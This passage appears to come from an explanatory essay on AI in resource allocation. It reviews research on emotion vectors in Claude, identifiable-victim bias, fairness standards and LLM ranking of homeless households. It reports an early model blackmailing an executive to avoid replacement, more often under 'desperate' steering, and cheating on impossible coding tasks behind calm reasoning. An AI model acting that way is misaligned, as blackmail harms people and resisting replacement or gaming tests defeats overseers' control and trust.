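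A model trained on Albania's past tenders would classify such a contract as clean. Brojka recommends filtering out tenders that investigators have flagged before training a model, which is sensible but removes only the schemes already discovered. U4 notes that a model trained only on prosecuted cases may learn to recognise only the kinds of corruption that get caught. Somebody will have to decide which past tenders were honest before software can judge new ones.

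## Whether today's language models are free of emotion and bias

A language model learns from far more than one country's tenders. Its training text includes novels, charity appeals, angry reviews and arguments about who deserves what, and the model can pick up habits from them that no designer chose. A points formula like the VI-SPDAT contains nothing that resembles an emotion, but it is harder to tell whether a language model does, and researchers have started to examine what happens inside these models.

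### Emotion concepts inside Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity, as long lists of numbers, while it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the lists across its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result, which they call an emotion vector, is a pattern that distinguishes stories about one emotion, such as desperation, from stories about the others.

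The vectors respond to what a text means as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the dose. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. The "desperate" vector became active in response to a message like many that a housing office would receive, from someone who had been out of work for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice.

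To test whether the vectors affect the model's choices, the researchers wrote 64 activities and asked the model which it preferred in each possible pair. They converted the answers into Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rank players from their results against each other. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. The researchers then "steered" the model by adding an emotion vector to its internal activations while it processed half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model would normally prefer to another half the time would be preferred about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile".

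Steering can change more serious behaviour too. In a fictional company, an early version of the model learned that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of trials. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) note in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the rate rose to 72 per cent when researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to zero when they did the opposite.

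The model also cheated more on impossible programming tasks when the researchers strengthened "desperate". *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, reports that the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical while it cheated. So even when a model explains an allocation calmly, something like an emotion may have influenced it.

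Steering also works in models other than Claude. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports effects in the expected direction in all nine small models tested. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know how the texts had been produced agreed that steering between anger and joy changed the texts' emotional tone, although steering towards anger mostly produced garbled profanity. But none of these experiments involved allocating anything, so they can't show whether a desperate letter from A would move him up a housing list.

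### Functional emotions and feelings

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person with an emotion and that depend on these internal representations. They stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything. A system needs some representation of anger to predict what an angry customer will write next, but it can have one without being angry. The same vectors also respond to the emotions of other people and of fictional characters. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and the researchers found no sign of a lasting mood.

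The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even the term "functional emotions" is too strong. In people, emotions help interpret a situation and then reorganise how the person responds. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action. They accept that Claude does something like interpreting situations. But researchers have not found one consistent brain pattern for each human emotion, so Goldenberg and Gross think a consistent "fear" vector is more likely to be a learned concept of fear than an emotion. They also see no evidence that the vectors reorganise the model's processing, but they say the study focused on the model's output, so it remains open whether such changes occur.

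This is a reasonable objection to the name, but it doesn't support the claim that a language model decides without emotional influence, because Goldenberg and Gross agree that the representations change what the model produces. If a caseworker pushes A down the list, he is worse off whether she was irritated or only behaved as if she were.

The study also doesn't support defenders of emotion, because changing a model's answers with a vector doesn't show that A or B matters to the model in Nussbaum's sense. A language model might therefore be susceptible to some of the distortions that people blame on emotion while lacking the concern that is supposed to make emotion valuable.

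### One named victim and a $5 budget

Experiments on the identifiable victim effect more closely resemble resource allocation. In March and April 2026, Raiyan ran ten such experiments on 16 models from nine companies and collected 51,955 usable answers. In the basic experiment, models read either a named person's story or statistics about a large group, then said how much of $5 to donate. Across 3,726 answers, the average donation was $4.06 for the identified victim and $3.79 for the group, a standardised difference (*d*) of 0.22.

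Raiyan describes this as about twice the effect in people. But the human figure, 0.10, seems to be Lee and Feeley's correlation for a single victim, which converts to a *d* of about 0.20. If so, the average model was about as biased as people were in those older studies, some of which have proved hard to replicate.

The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Gift to identified victim | Gift to statistical victims | *d* |
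|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B, base version | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

Some values of *d* make the differences in gifts look larger than they were. Because *d* divides the difference between average gifts by how much the gifts vary, a model that gives almost the same answer every time can have a sizeable *d* even when the difference is tiny. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the identified victim only five cents less, and that result was not statistically significant.

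Raiyan suspects that instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, strengthens the effect because human raters reward warm responses to a sad story. The results for the two versions of Llama 3 70B fit this explanation. A test of two smaller Llama models was inconclusive because the base version often failed to give a usable answer and the tuned version always gave $5. Raiyan also links the reversed effect to training for reasoning. That fits the result for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading model, still showed a large effect in favour of the named victim.

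Whether the reversal is a bias depends on the standard used to judge it. GPT-5.2 gave more to the larger group, and someone who wants to help as many people as possible might approve. Someone who thinks each appeal deserves the same response would fault both GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

Another experiment tested whether models would do better if they reasoned first. These were the average gifts across all the models:

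| Instruction | Gift to identified victim | Gift to statistical victims | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings and daily lives | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning nearly tripled the effect. Raiyan suggests that each sympathetic sentence a model writes makes the next one more likely, which leads to a bigger gift, but has not yet checked this against the models' written reasoning.

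Explicitly utilitarian reasoning removed the effect, mainly by raising gifts to the statistical victims. In the experiments by Small and colleagues, by contrast, people who did arithmetic first became more consistent by giving less to Rokia. But the utilitarian instruction also sets the value the model applies. In the housing example, a model that followed it would probably favour B over A, so the instruction would be a poor way to remove bias in a city that had chosen to allocate housing by need.

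The models showed this bias even though they correctly described the identifiable victim effect 94.5 per cent of the time when Raiyan asked directly. A short lesson about the effect left gifts to the identified victim unchanged and reduced gifts to the others by 18 cents, which widened the gap.

In the version closest to an allocator's job, models saw both appeals and were asked to divide the $5. On average, they gave $2.47 to Rokia and $1.28 to the fund for the larger group, and kept the rest. When they read full stories, they gave practically the same amount to one person as to eight. The money was hypothetical, but most of the numbers a language model would handle in a housing office are also hypothetical until someone acts on its answer.

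### What models do when told to be fair

An office could remove names and stories from its files. If it then told a model only to be "fair", the result would depend on what the model treats as fair. Hosseini and Khanna tested this with problems that people had already answered in a 2007 study. In one of them, three people must share three items and $5 in cash, and they value the items as follows:

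| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | $45 | $30 | $25 |
| Person 2 | $35 | $40 | $25 |
| Person 3 | $50 | $5 | $45 |

If each person gets the item with their own number and Person 2 also gets the cash, everyone ends up with $45 of value, but Person 3 would rather have Item 1. If the cash goes to Person 3 instead, nobody envies anyone else, but the values become $45, $40 and $50. To get the highest total, the allocator must give Items 1 and 3 to Person 3, which leaves Person 1 with at most $5.

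Fifty-five per cent of human participants proposed the perfectly equal division. GPT-4o proposed it in 8 of 100 attempts and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never did. Across the ten problems, the models rarely equalised outcomes unless the equal division was also envy-free. They more often chose allocations that were envy-free or economically efficient.

Yet some models favoured equality when they could choose from a list of four or five allocations. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal allocation more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it more than 70 per cent of the time in four of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B still almost never picked the equal allocation.

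In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to allocate items "fairly" in thousands of computer-generated problems, typically with five people and 15 items. The models achieved 92 to 94 per cent of the highest possible total value, but they left a lot of envy. On average, the most envious person in GPT-4o's allocations valued their own bundle only about 35 per cent as much as somebody else's, even after the best item was removed from that other bundle. The figure was 36 per cent for Claude and 17 per cent for Gemini. A standard algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's benefits eliminated this kind of envy and still reached 86 per cent of the highest total.

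Han and colleagues put models in the position of a recipient. They gave each model the treasure problems that 150 people had answered and asked whether it would accept its share or, in some versions, swap with another pirate. The models' answers matched those of the people given the same problems from 55 per cent of the time for DeepSeek-R1 to 67 per cent for the much smaller Phi-4. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model tested, matched 61 per cent of the time. Tossing a coin would match about half of the yes-or-no answers. People also disagreed with one another, so a model that always gives the same answer to a question could not have matched them all.

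Most models accepted envy-free shares more often than people did, and less often accepted shares that met only weaker standards. They took more than 80 per cent of the swaps that benefited both sides, while people took less than half. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, though many people did.

### Why the studies disagree

Depending on the study, models seem to give the most weight to total welfare, equality or avoiding envy. The tasks explain much more of this variation than the models do. Differences between models can't explain all of it, because Hosseini and Khanna tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and so did Cookson and colleagues.

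Recognising an equal division is easier than finding one. Five people and 15 items allow over 30 billion allocations, and Cookson and colleagues did not let the models write out any reasoning. Giving each item to whoever values it most takes only one comparison per item and produces the highest total welfare. Hosseini and Khanna found that models often described handing out items one by one in roughly this way, and that they made mistakes in their comparisons. The models' apparent preference for total welfare may therefore come partly from using this simpler method.

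A shortcut can't explain all of this, though. Cookson and colleagues also gave the models the definition of a low-envy allocation as a pure mathematics problem, without mentioning fairness or people. The models' allocations normally created more envy when some people valued everything much more highly than others did, but this no longer happened with GPT-4o and Gemini in the mathematical version. These two models could evidently produce less envy than they had when asked to be fair, so the word "fairly" seems to have led them to give weight to total welfare.

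The role a model is given also matters. A model acting as a planner can increase the total by giving nearly everything to one person, but a model acting as a pirate and asked about its own share has no total to maximise. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models and found that the standard the models applied depended largely on the question. Models that saw only their own bundle mostly checked whether it was worth a quarter of the treasure. When asked about swapping, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the allocation was already envy-free. An office could therefore change the values its software applies by rewording a question.

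Finally, the studies measure different things. Dividing the cash so that everyone has $45 is the most equal solution to the three-item problem, but it isn't envy-free. A model that chooses the envy-free division would seem to ignore equality in one study and to apply a strict standard of fairness in another.

Models show yet another pattern when cases are described in words. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 medical dilemmas in which both options were defensible. All the models put justice ahead of the patient's benefit, and they mostly treated justice as equal shares, with little regard for who was sickest. They favoured justice when a committee was deciding, but moved towards the patient's benefit when doctors were deciding and towards the patient's wishes when the patient was. Committees decided in about 60 per cent of the dilemmas,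 which may have exaggerated the overall preference for justice. Even so, a model that leans towards equal shares would be a poor choice for a housing office that allocates homes by need.

These tendencies are hard to remove because models acquire them in training, not from a written rule that someone could edit. Han and colleagues trained two models on people's answers to the treasure problems. One learned to copy the most common answer, and the other became much less accurate on the questions about swapping. The researchers think the available data are too limited to teach a model the range of views people hold.

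Similar explanations can also hide different priorities. Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Would an LLM Do?*, asked six models to choose among policies on homelessness in four cities. Apart from one small model, the models agreed on the best policy 70 to 80 per cent of the time and justified their choices in similar language. Their full rankings agreed much less, with correlations from 0.31 to 0.65. This may not matter much if a city can fund only one policy, but it matters a lot when software has to rank hundreds of households.

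### Ranking real households

Pokharel and colleagues gave models that job, using questionnaires that homeless people in St. Louis had answered between 2021 and 2024. To keep the answers private, they used only models small enough to run on their own computers, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. Each model compared about 40 per cent of all possible pairs of households, and the researchers combined its choices into a ranking. A model's first and second rankings often had little in common, and the table gives the correlation between them for each group.

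| Group | Households | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

For young people, DeepSeek's first ranking would have been almost no help in predicting its second. A household near the top on Monday could easily have been in the middle on Tuesday with the same answers on file. Software is supposed to eliminate this kind of noise, and DeepSeek can't be applying the city's preferred rule properly, whichever rule that is, if its rankings vary this much.

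The models also differed. Llama's rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the VI-SPDAT in every group, from −0.07 to −0.20, while DeepSeek's had a slightly positive one, from 0.04 to 0.22. The VI-SPDAT has serious faults, so departing from it isn't necessarily a mistake, but the models' rankings didn't seem to follow a better standard. The questions that most influenced a ranking changed from one run to the next, and they often included ones that people had left blank.

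The models also did not predict which households caseworkers would place in intensive housing any better than the existing scores did. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT ranked a household that got such a place above one that didn't about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for Llama and 52 per cent for DeepSeek. For families and young people, none of the rankings did much better than guessing.

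Larger models were steadier in the researchers' other experiment, which used ten published pairs of households, and usually gave the same answer when asked about the same pair ten times. But without risk forecasts, they favoured the more vulnerable household in some pairs and the one with better prospects in others. A city that tested such a model only by repeating cases might conclude that it was consistent and miss that it followed no recognisable rule.

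### Giving the model an objective

The most effective remedy in these studies was to specify a standard of fairness instead of asking for fairness in general. Cookson and colleagues found that naming and defining a standard reduced envy somewhat, and that stating it purely as a mathematical objective worked best. The mathematical objective didn't work for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which continued to favour a high total. A city that can write its goal as a formula may not need a language model to allocate resources, because an ordinary optimiser can follow the formula exactly. The model could instead read letters and interview notes and pass the relevant facts to the optimiser, though a vivid letter might still affect which facts it picked out.

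None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026. Hosseini and Khanna and Cookson and colleagues used models from 2024. Zhao and colleagues included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Raiyan included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer models are much more capable, so they would probably make fewer arithmetical mistakes and might rank households far more consistently. It is harder to guess which values they would apply if nobody specified any. The leading models in Raiyan's study differed even in whether they favoured the named victim, and in the study by Han and colleagues the most advanced models were no closer to people's judgements than some of the small ones.
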